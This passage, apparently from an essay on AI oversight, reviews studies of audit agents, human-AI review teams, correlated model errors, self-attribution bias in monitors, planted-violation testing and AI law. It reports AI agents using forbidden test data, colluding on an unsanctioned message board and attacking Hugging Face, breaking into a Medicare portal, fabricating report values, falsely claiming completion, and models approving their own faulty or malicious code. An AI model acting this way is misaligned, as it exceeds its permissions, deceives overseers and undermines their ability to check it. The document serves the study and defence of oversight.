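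*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing programs that already work roughly like this. DiscoveryAgent is an AI system that carries out scientific research largely on its own and saves a record of every step. Separate audit agents can search the record, find the code behind a result, rerun an analysis and answer a scientist's questions in a chat.

In one project, DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations and had been told not to use the data reserved for testing the model. An audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of that data and identified the round of work in which it happened. The researchers went back to an earlier saved state, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the research from there, so they didn't have to start over.

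### Programs that audit alone

Queen and colleagues also tested how well an audit agent works without a person. They took 50 claims that DiscoveryAgent had made at the end of a project and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The agent had to find the altered claims and cite evidence against them from the record. They repeated the test with five different selections of altered claims, and scored the agent by a measure called F1:

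F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The strongest of three AI models, acting as the auditor, averaged an F1 score of 0.965, where 1 means flagging every altered claim and nothing else. Its average fell to 0.268 when it received only the report and not the record. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims. An outside auditor who receives only a company's published report is probably in much the same position.

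The score of 0.965 would mean less in an ordinary audit, where far fewer than half of the claims are false. If the auditor had the same error rate on true and false claims, the score would correspond to catching 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flagging 3.5% of true ones. With one false claim in 100, only about 22% of the claims it flagged would be false.

The way the record is organised also matters. Auditors did worse on records from two other AI research systems than on DiscoveryAgent's, even though the evidence was usually there. One altered report inflated a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found only pointed to another file with the true value. Another report left out a warning, and all three auditors who could have noticed missed it, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. DiscoveryAgent's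 developers ran this comparison and had designed its records for audit agents, so it isn't surprising that their system did better, but the results still show that a complete log can be hard to audit.

This experiment tested whether a report matched its record. It couldn't test whether the research was sound, and an auditor that relies on a record will be misled if the record is false. Nobody had tampered with these records, and deliberate deception is probably much harder to find. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that people with AI assistance barely beat chance at telling tampered research records from sound ones. The best AI models probably did somewhat better but still missed most of the faults.

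### Programs that help a person

Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour each to find errors in a research paper that contained planted ones. All eight had the paper and the computer code, and four also had an audit agent and the saved research record.

| Average per person | Paper and code | With audit agent and record |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

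The four reviewers working without the agent reported 21 findings, one of which matched a planted error. The assisted reviewers reported 33, of which 14 matched. Assistance therefore seems to have raised accuracy here as well as the number of findings. The assisted reviewers' other 19 findings weren't necessarily wrong, since a paper can contain errors that nobody planted.

But with four people in each group, one unusually good reviewer can change the average a lot. The assisted reviewers also had the research record, which the others lacked and which made a very large difference when the agent worked alone. Some of the improvement may come from the record, although few people could have read much of it in an hour without a program to search it. The experiment also didn't test the agent auditing this paper by itself, so it can't show how much the people contributed. They helped at least once,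 when the agent flagged a statistical inconsistency and withdrew the claim after one reviewer pointed to a figure that explained it.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that tested AI help at each stage of an audit. In it, 71 students tried to find failures in a chatbot that recommends products to shoppers. They wrote messages (probes) meant to make it fail, for example by asking which supplements a customer's mother could take instead of medication she can't afford. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI and 12 minutes with it, and about half had the AI first, so practice shouldn't explain the difference in results.

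In the assisted session, one program suggested probes, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. The students chose what to send, read the chatbot's answers unaided, and made the final decision on what counted as a failure. A fourth program grouped the finished reports for the people responsible for the chatbot, who decided which failures mattered.

| | Without AI | With AI |
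|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
| Probes that the student judged successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Probes rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Thirty students did better with it, six did worse, and 35 found nothing with or without AI help.

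Speed explains little of the improvement, because students with AI help sent only a quarter more probes. They also tried more kinds of attack, averaging 3.3 each instead of 2.5. But as a group, the unaided students had already tried every kind on the researchers' list at least once. A company with many auditors might therefore gain less variety from AI suggestions than a company with one. Some students also found that the suggestions narrowed their thinking, and began writing probes in the same style.

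It is less clear that the assisted students were more accurate, because they judged for themselves whether a probe had succeeded. Students rated 12.9% of the probes they wrote themselves as successful in the assisted session, against 4.4% in the unaided one. They may have learned from the suggestions, or the flagging program may have made them more willing to call an answer a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from.

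The flagging program flagged most of the assisted probes (275 of 310), and students entered the same type of failure as the program for 264 of them. Yet they judged that the attack had worked in only 51 probes, so for more than 200 they adopted the program's failure label even though they thought the attack hadn't worked. They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

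This looks like automation bias, though some of the unedited drafts may have needed no changes. The longer reports and higher severity ratings could make an audit more convincing without making it more accurate. In this study, assistance clearly helped people look for failures, but it may have weakened their judgment of what they found.

### When a team does worse than the program

An auditor who uses an AI program usually does better than one who doesn't, but a company can also run its audits with the program alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. It is the broadest evidence available on all three options, though few of the tasks resemble an audit of a robotaxi fleet. The same researchers published a similar analysis in 2024, mostly of older kinds of AI.

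| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The numbers are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, +0.53 means the average team scores at about the 70th percentile of people working alone, and −0.35 means it scores at about the 36th percentile of whichever would have done better alone, the person or the AI. The apparent worsening since 2024 may be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the newer figure runs from −0.52 to −0.18.

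A person and a program working together can do worse than the better of the two alone, because the person overrules the program at the wrong times. Suppose a program judges whether 1,000 decisions were lawful and gets 900 right. A reviewer overrules 5% of its correct judgments and 30% of its wrong ones, which introduces 45 errors and corrects 30. Together they get 885 right. The reviewer was six times as likely to overrule a wrong judgment as a correct one, but still made the result worse because the program made nine times as many correct judgments as wrong ones.

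Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't settle what would work best for a particular audit. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included a test of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. They treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways too. The hypothesis is consistent with Park and colleagues' results. Their students gained from a program that suggested probes, and mostly accepted the output of the one that wrote their reports.

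The 2026 analysis is itself a large audit by AI. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the papers that seemed relevant and extracted the numbers, and will repeat the process as new studies appear. The human authors checked 30 papers at each of three stages. Even if a check of 30 papers found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. A second AI from a different model family checked more papers and mostly agreed with the first, but the two may make some of the same mistakes. The close match with the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand on almost entirely different studies, is more reassuring.

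### People and programs miss different errors

If a person and a program tend to miss different things, combining what each finds should catch more than either would alone. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for measuring what AI agents can do. Each task has instructions, a reference solution, a scoring script and a software environment. AI models compared these parts and looked for contradictions.

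In a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks, the models found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. Human reviewers, including nine subject experts, had missed all of them over several rounds of review. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution read another. In a second, the instructions asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the scoring script looked for drug names. Each part looked reasonable alone, so a reviewer could find the error only by comparing the parts.

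A second benchmark provided a test in the other direction, because experts had independently revised some of its tasks and corrected 24 separate issues.

| Auditor | Expert-found issues matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Weakest single model | 8 of 24 |
| Best single model | 13 of 24 |
| All five models combined | 20 of 24 |

Every model missed an ambiguous definition of a "frequency ratio", and most of the issues they only partly identified depended on conventions within a scientific field. But all five models flagged that one reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. The experts had let this omission pass. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the solution knew the reason for dropping them. Specialists may overlook an unstated assumption because they share it, but that reason doesn't apply to a program that compares the documents line by line.

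Combining different models helped a lot, but less than it would have if their misses were independent. The five models each missed between 11 and 16 of the 24 issues. Multiplying their miss rates gives about 5%, so if the misses were independent, all five models would have missed the same issue only about once. Instead, four issues had no exact match from any model. Some issues were probably hard for all of these models, and a sixth similar model might not have found them either.

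A combined search also produces more to check. The five models audited 50 tasks in under 12 minutes for less than $15, but returned 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 that matched no expert correction in under an hour. At about 13 seconds each, they had time to set aside minor complaints but hardly enough to verify a subtle one. Twenty-four findings looked like strong candidates for real errors, and removing duplicates left five groups of problems. An expert would have to confirm each before anyone changed the benchmark.

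The experiment also suited AI, because everything the models had to compare was text or code. A program could similarly compare a robotaxi company's stated rule for school buses with the company's software and logs. But it might miss something that would be obvious to a crossing guard who had watched the cars at the same corner for months.

### An audit that finds nothing

Auditors can also repeat an audit until they find no more faults. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used this method when they had AI agents rewrite ten standard Linux programs. One set of agents wrote the code, then a fresh agent audited it against the program's manual. If the auditing agent found a fault, the first agents repaired it and another audit followed.

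The audits found many real defects. In one program, an auditing agent reading the code suspected that an error could leave the program in the wrong state. The agent wrote an input to trigger the error, and the program looped forever, as the agent had predicted.

But some large faults survived. In `less`, a program for reading text, 11 options did nothing because the code recorded the user's choice but never used it. These faults survived four audits, and the program passed almost all of its tests. `make`, which assembles other software from its source code, went through more than 20 audits and passed all the tests the agents had written. When the researchers tried it on real software, it could build little beyond a simple program. They needed about another week to find and add the missing features.

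Repeating an audit can catch faults that earlier audits missed by chance, but not faults in a blind spot that every audit shares. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program contains a serious fault, and each audit has a 50% chance of finding it, with no false alarms. If the audits are independent, four clean results reduce the probability of a fault to about 6%. If instead the auditor always finds the same half of possible faults and never the other half, the probability falls to 33% after the first clean audit and stays there, even after 20 more.

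The agents that wrote `make` also wrote many of its tests, and both the tests and the audits relied on the same manual. Some tests checked that a program accepted an option but not that the option had any effect. Trying to build the Linux kernel was a different kind of check, much as measuring a Volkswagen's exhaust on the road differed from testing it in the laboratory again.

Auditors also sometimes reported faults that didn't exist. One auditor of the search program `grep` wrongly concluded that it should reject a negative limit on the number of results, although the manual defines what a negative limit does. The agents changed the program to reject it, which introduced a fault that remained until the next audit found and reversed the mistake.

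Despite these weaknesses, the finished programs did better than the standard human-written versions when Shafique and colleagues tested both with random input. The tests found five distinct failures in the AI-written programs and 19 in the human-written ones. Random input exposes crashes and endless loops well, but it wouldn't reveal an option that silently does nothing. The researchers concluded that the larger programs needed manual testing and realistic use as well as audits, and that an auditor's acceptance wasn't strong evidence that a program was complete.

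### METR's audit of 1,200 agents

In August 2026, outside investigators had to audit a record that AI agents had written and that was too large to read. It came from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

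The investigators were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). If all three had read for eight hours a day, at one minute per message or file, they would have read about 8,600, or 12% of the total.

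The investigators used AI to help analyse the record, including models similar to those involved in the incident. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist and one of the investigators, called the analysis "very credulous".

Even if a program misses no messages, it can mislead an investigator by summarising the agents' justifications as fact. The agents' messages contained these justifications alongside records of what they did, and repeating them uncritically can make a violation look like a reasonable decision. A plausible account can also fool a human investigator, but a human would normally expect suspects to defend themselves. The similarity between the models may have made the problem worse, as it might when a model audits its own work,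 though Wijk's remark doesn't establish that. An investigator can reduce the risk by having the program cite the original messages and checking its main conclusions against logs of what the agents did.

The investigation produced a 91-page report, which The Indian Express calls the most comprehensive account of the incident so far. But OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigators to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents' activity had gone on for about two months. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole period in less depth. Outsiders therefore depend mainly on the company's account for the rest of those two months, and they can't tell whether an independent review would have changed it.

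The causes are even harder to establish from messages. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR called for independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants these investigations to find out how training and working conditions led to the misbehaviour, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators couldn't answer the second question even by reading all 70,000 messages and files perfectly, because these record only what the agents actually did. They would have to run the models again under different conditions.

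## Requirements for oversight tools and for those who check them

METR's investigators needed AI to get through 70,000 messages and files, and then had to allow for its tendency to believe what it read. If a program checks the device, something else has to check the program, and something else again has to check that. Etzioni and Etzioni trace the problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guardians, and admit that they have "no new answer". But their 2016 articles contain two partial answers. A guardian can be simpler than the system it guards, as a circuit breaker is, and people can keep an off switch.

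### A simple checker and an off switch

Some oversight tools can be tested directly, so they don't need a second tool to watch them. An electrician can test a circuit breaker by passing a known current through it and seeing whether it trips. An engineer can test a speed monitor the same way. Fifteen speed limits and every whole-number speed from 0 to 100 mph make only 1,515 combinations, and a few lines of code can run them all and compare each result with the right answer. This works because the rule compares two numbers. A tool that checks whether a loan decision depended on a proxy for race can't be tested this exhaustively, because nobody can list every possible application along with the right answer. Such a tool will probably be complicated, and somebody will have to check it too.

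A simple checker also has to be hard to fool. According to *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a guardian must be capable enough that the system it oversees can't outwit or short-circuit it. For example, a speed monitor that relies on the car's own readings will approve a car doing 40 mph if the car reports 30, even if engineers have carefully tested the monitor's arithmetic.

A complicated program can also produce findings that are simple to verify. If an auditing program flags a loan application, for example, a clerk can resubmit the application to check the finding. But this helps only with violations the program reports. If it reports none, the clerk has nothing to check, and the court has to judge how good the program is at finding violations.

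The Etzionis' other answer is that people should be able to switch off both the operational and the oversight program. This seems to conflict with their proposal that a monitor should be able to overrule a reckless driver, but they explain in a footnote that anyone driving the car remains subject to its monitor and can escape it only by idling the car or no longer using it.

It matters who can stop an autonomous device. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* gives the final authority to those who build and use AI, because they are held responsible for it. In Austin, Waymo had that authority, and it kept its cars running when the school district asked it to stop at certain hours. The California DMV could order the cars off the freeways because the permit system gave the agency its own authority to do so.

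The holder of an off switch also has to know when to use it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, but nobody noticed what it was doing. *The “big red button” is too late* objects that an emergency button is used when a system has, in effect, already "gone rogue", which in many cases is too late. If a device acts faster than people can follow, the warning will usually come from an oversight program, so an off switch depends on a good checker and can't replace one.

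In the opinion piece *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI*, Etzioni (2016) suggested dividing power among several guardians so that they check one another. That helps only if the guardians don't all miss the same things.

### What makes a checker independent

Two checkers have independent errors if one is no more likely to miss a violation when the other has missed it. A checker has independent information if its evidence doesn't come from the device or the company it is checking. It has independent interests if whoever runs it doesn't gain or lose from what it finds.

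A checker may be independent in some ways but not others. METR's staff didn't work for OpenAI, but OpenAI decided which week they could examine, and some of the models that helped them resembled the ones under investigation. BusPatrol's cameras gave Austin evidence that Waymo couldn't alter, but BusPatrol earns a share of every fine, so it benefits from finding more violations.

Etzioni and Etzioni think AI guardians are much less likely than human inspectors to violate privacy or intellectual property, because the guardians "have no motives or interests of their own". Even if that is true of the program, the people who choose it and set its threshold may have interests. For example, a company comparing two monitors could pick the one that raises fewer alarms and call it more accurate.

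Independent information is often the easiest to arrange. Manheim and Homewood give the speedometer as an example of a device that makes oversight possible, since it measures speed better than a person can judge it. But a speedometer is part of the car, and if it reads low, the driver and any monitor connected to it will both underestimate the speed. A police radar gun measures speed separately, so it doesn't share that fault.

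Independent errors are harder to arrange, and a little arithmetic shows what they are worth. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share m of all violations, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Then:

share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each checker misses 20% of 1,000 violations, this gives:

| Correlation of misses | Violations that both miss |
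|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 88 |
| 0.6 | 136 |
| 0.9 | 184 |
| 1 | 200 |

The second checker finds 160 of the 200 violations that the first one missed if their misses are independent, but only 16 if their misses have a correlation of 0.9. The cost is the same in both cases.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A second checker from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%, though that baseline is somewhat low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well. Models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often.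 So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers.

One pair that stood out was a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An auditor who used both as independent checkers would in effect have had only one.

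Shared mistakes are especially harmful when one model checks another, because the checker tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

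Someone choosing a pair of checkers can't measure this by counting how often they agree, since two accurate checkers agree most of the time anyway. If both are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. An older measure that Goel and colleagues build on corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

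The overlap is the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong. If it is 94% for two such checkers instead of the expected 82%, the error consistency is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. Both checkers are then wrong on 7% of cases, compared with 1% if they were independent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that models assign to each answer. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

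The same problem occurs in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, they are as useful as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At 0.77, the three models are as useful as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are as useful as about 2.1.

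None of these experiments involved watching a device, and many of the models are now old. Models that make the same errors on exam questions may not miss the same illegal U-turns. Still, better models tended to share more mistakes, which is a good reason to measure how much two checkers' mistakes overlap before relying on both.

### Models that audit their own work

The simplest way to check an AI agent is to ask the same model whether its last action was safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that they rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as something they had just done than when someone presented it in a fresh conversation. In a simulation where models could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10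 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own earlier action.

The bias did the most harm when code was faulty or malicious, which is when a checker is most needed. In fresh conversations, models rated a randomly chosen working piece of code above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated code in the same response in which they had written it, because their ratings rose mainly for faulty code. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code it had written after following a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Letting models reason more didn't reliably help.

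Merely telling a model that it had written the code caused little bias. The bias came from the code's position in the conversation, and was strongest when the model really had written the code. Developers can easily miss this bias because they usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples that the monitors didn't produce. A monitor can do well on those examples and much worse on the actions it has to judge in use.

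Starting a fresh conversation is an easy remedy, but the model still has the same blind spots. In *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), AI agents installed 200 software applications and filled them with realistic data so that other agents could practise on them. One agent built each environment and a separate agent audited it. For ten applications, the paper compared a fresh audit by the builder's own model with an audit by a different model.

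The audit by the builder's model and the audit by a different model both detected all the critical issues. The different model found an average of 2.1 further issues per application, mostly of low to moderate severity. In OpenELIS, a program for medical laboratories, comments in the setup code attributed the patient data to the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control. The builder's model accepted the data as realistic, while the other model found from the code that the builder had simply typed the data in.

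This modestly favours using a different model. Ten applications is a small sample, and nobody had planted the issues in advance, so a critical fault that both audits missed wouldn't appear in the comparison. The extra findings also came from checking the code itself instead of relying on a comment, and the builder's model could be instructed to do that.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, about 21 more errors for the same number of reviews. The two models' findings also overlapped less than those from two sessions with one model.

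But two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped by being a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third company scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work. Unlike Khullar and colleagues, Song found no significant benefit from a fresh session alone, though listing the errors in a document is a different task from rating one action. Song's study is a single-author preprint, and its records of the same-model reviews were incomplete enough that Song excluded one set.

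On this evidence, a company should never let a model approve its own action within the same conversation, and should probably use a different model that is at least as capable for the second check. But even Song's best pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

### Measuring a checker with planted violations

The most direct way to find out how much a checker misses is to plant known violations in the record. Suppose a company plants 100 and the checker catches 80. Its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 72% and 88%. If the checker also found 40 real violations, there were probably about 50 real ones in all, and it missed about ten.

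If nobody can plant violations, two checkers can provide a rougher estimate of how many there are. Suppose checker A finds 40 violations, checker B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. B found 60% of A's violations, so if its 30 findings are also 60% of all violations, the total is about 50. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. But the method assumes that the checkers' errors are independent. If there are another 50 violations of a kind that neither checker can recognise, the true total is 100 but the estimate is still 50.

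Planted violations have a similar weakness, since they test a checker only on what somebody thought to plant. If they are easier to spot than real ones, the measured sensitivity will be too high. It helps to copy them from real incidents, including those the checker missed the first time. Auditors should also plant lawful acts that look illegal, such as a proper right turn on red, to measure the false-alarm rate.

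A company can't send a robotaxi past a real school bus to test a monitor, but it can add a recording of an old violation to the cases that reviewers receive. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted cases, so that nobody mistakes them for real violations or learns to recognise them.

Given the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, a monitor for software agents also needs a test in which the tester tempts the agent to commit a violation itself, rather than planting a finished one. Khullar and colleagues added comments to program files, supposedly from the code's maintainers, that encouraged insecure changes. They kept the cases in which the model complied and then asked it to rate the result. A company can run such a test in a closed environment where the insecure code does no harm.

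### What an oversight tool needs

The failures in Austin, Tempe and Canberra, together with the experiments, suggest eight requirements. Each is of little use unless someone can test whether a tool meets it.

| Requirement | Failure that it prevents | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from outside the device | The device and its checker misread the same red light | Compare the device's record with an outside camera at random times |
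| Protected logs | Somebody edits or deletes the entry that proves a violation | Alter an entry in a copy of the log and see whether the tool reports it |
| Findings linked to evidence | A confident summary hides a mistake | Trace a random sample of findings back to the original records |
| Measured error rates | A checker that catches almost nothing reports a clean record | Plant violations and lawful lookalikes |
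| An alert load that people can handle | Reviewers approve by habit or skip cases | Plant violations on the busiest day and late in a shift |
| Authority and time to intervene | The overseer sees harm coming and can't stop it | Hold unannounced drills and time them from first sign to safe stop |
| Retesting after each update | An old result vouches for new software | Repeat the planted tests on the new version before release |
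| Limits on personal data | A tool for watching a device becomes a tool for watching people | Try to retrieve data after its deletion date, and review who has opened what |

A device's own account of its work is weak evidence. In *Gym-Anything*, the agents doing the building claimed to have finished when the software was stuck on a setup screen. The auditing agents therefore examined screenshots, logs and files, and could run the software themselves. Aggarwal and colleagues also used an auditor to check whether agents had completed their tasks. They didn't show it the agents' reasoning, because seeing it biased the auditor's judgment. An auditor still needs to see the agents' instructions, as OpenAI's GitHub case showed.

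Linking findings to evidence can expose made-up results. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, an agent using digital-forensics software followed the right procedure but made up the file fingerprints in its report instead of copying them from the screen. A separate integrity check caught this. The check flagged 21 high-scoring runs, of which 15 involved real shortcuts, so a person still had to look at the evidence for each.

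Engineers can protect a log with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes completely if anyone alters one character. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so an edit to an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A company that controls the whole log could recompute the later hashes, so it should send the latest one to a regulator every day. This exposes later tampering but can't show that an entry was true when the device recorded it. Hashes also make privacy a little easier to protect, because a company can delete a video of passers-by and keep its hash, though the hash can't show what was in the video.

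Any measurement of how good a tool is should account for the number of alerts it raises. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations and raises 900 alerts a day. Three reviewers who each spend five hours a day on alerts, at two minutes per alert, can examine 450. If they pick alerts at random, the monitor and reviewers together catch at most 45% of violations. The company can hire more reviewers or add a second program to filter the alerts. Either way, it should plant violations at the start of the process and count how many reach a person who acts on them.

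Detecting a problem, deciding what to do and stopping the device must together take less time than the device needs to do the harm. If an agent copies 1,000 customer records a minute from a database of 100,000, it finishes in 100 minutes. Oversight that takes an hour would save 40,000 records. If two agents each copied half the database at that speed, they would finish in 50 minutes, and the same oversight would save none.

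### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these requirements mandatory for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems include most programs that assess people's creditworthiness, so the Act would cover the Etzionis' bank.

- Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output, and stop it safely.
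- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, and banks keep theirs under financial-services rules.

These articles cover logs, authority and the off switch fairly well, but none of them requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training doesn't prevent automation bias, yet an organisation could train its staff about it and never learn whether they notice any errors. Manheim and Homewood point out that the Act leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight, and they cite the worry that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell". A standard could require organisations to test their overseers with planted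 errors.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring. A week before that, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

These articles don't apply to most cars. The Act leaves motor vehicles, along with aircraft and many drones, to older laws that require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. When the European Commission writes new technical rules under those laws, it has to take into account the Act's design requirements, including Articles 12 and 14, but it doesn't have to consider the duties of users in Article 26. Driving software keeps changing after approval, so it also needs checking while the cars are in use.

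A planned UN regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, make a documented case that the vehicle is safe, monitor their systems in service and report safety-related events to the authorities. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. New UN vehicle regulations take about half a year after adoption to enter into force, so even if it passes then, the duties couldn't begin before 2027. The United States doesn't belong to the agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, so the regulation wouldn't by itself change anything for Waymo's cars in Austin.

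In the United States, Illinois has an audit law for companies that develop AI, and California has a registry of AI auditors. Both have more to do with auditors' independence than with any particular car or drone.

### When a law requires an overseer

A law that requires human oversight could do harm if the overseer can't do the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. It focuses on people who review individual decisions, such as a judge who receives a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend.

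Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when they have serious effects. An agency might satisfy such a rule by having an employee approve each result. Other policies are stricter. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that use facial recognition.

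Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms fail in two ways. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Instead of having to defend a biased algorithm, an agency can point to the person who reviews its output. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame in place of the agency or the company that sold the program. Green also observes that governments often defend algorithms as evidence-based while offering little evidence that human oversight works.

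He doesn't conclude that governments should ban algorithms or let them decide alone. He proposes to put the burden of proof on the agency, in two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and gives evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
2. The public reviews this justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm until it has been approved through a democratic process.

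An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would fail the first stage even with a very good overseer.

Some scholars reply that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list other roles, such as treating the people affected with dignity, slowing a process down, and giving someone the job of justifying the result. An applicant who is refused a loan may want to explain her case to a person, even if they are no better than the program at predicting defaults. This reply is fair, but it supports Green on one point, which is that if the law requires a person for the applicant's sake, it shouldn't count that person as a safeguard against errors.

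Others think better institutions can repair human oversight. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives, for example by having them decide in groups and limiting their terms. Green's proposal allows this, since an agency could adopt such a design and then test it. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the law should require human oversight first and improve it later, or require the evidence first.

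The most difficult objection for Green is that an algorithm may make better decisions than the procedure it would replace. He accepts that some research finds algorithms more accurate, fair and consistent than public servants. If an agency has to keep its old procedure until it has gathered evidence and won public approval, people will keep suffering from that procedure's mistakes. In some cases, the algorithm may also do better alone than with a human reviewer, as Vaccaro and colleagues' averages suggest. Green would then have the agency leave the algorithm out of the decision because the oversight doesn't work, even if the algorithm alone would make fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace. Whether that is right depends on how much accuracy people should give up to have a human decide their case.

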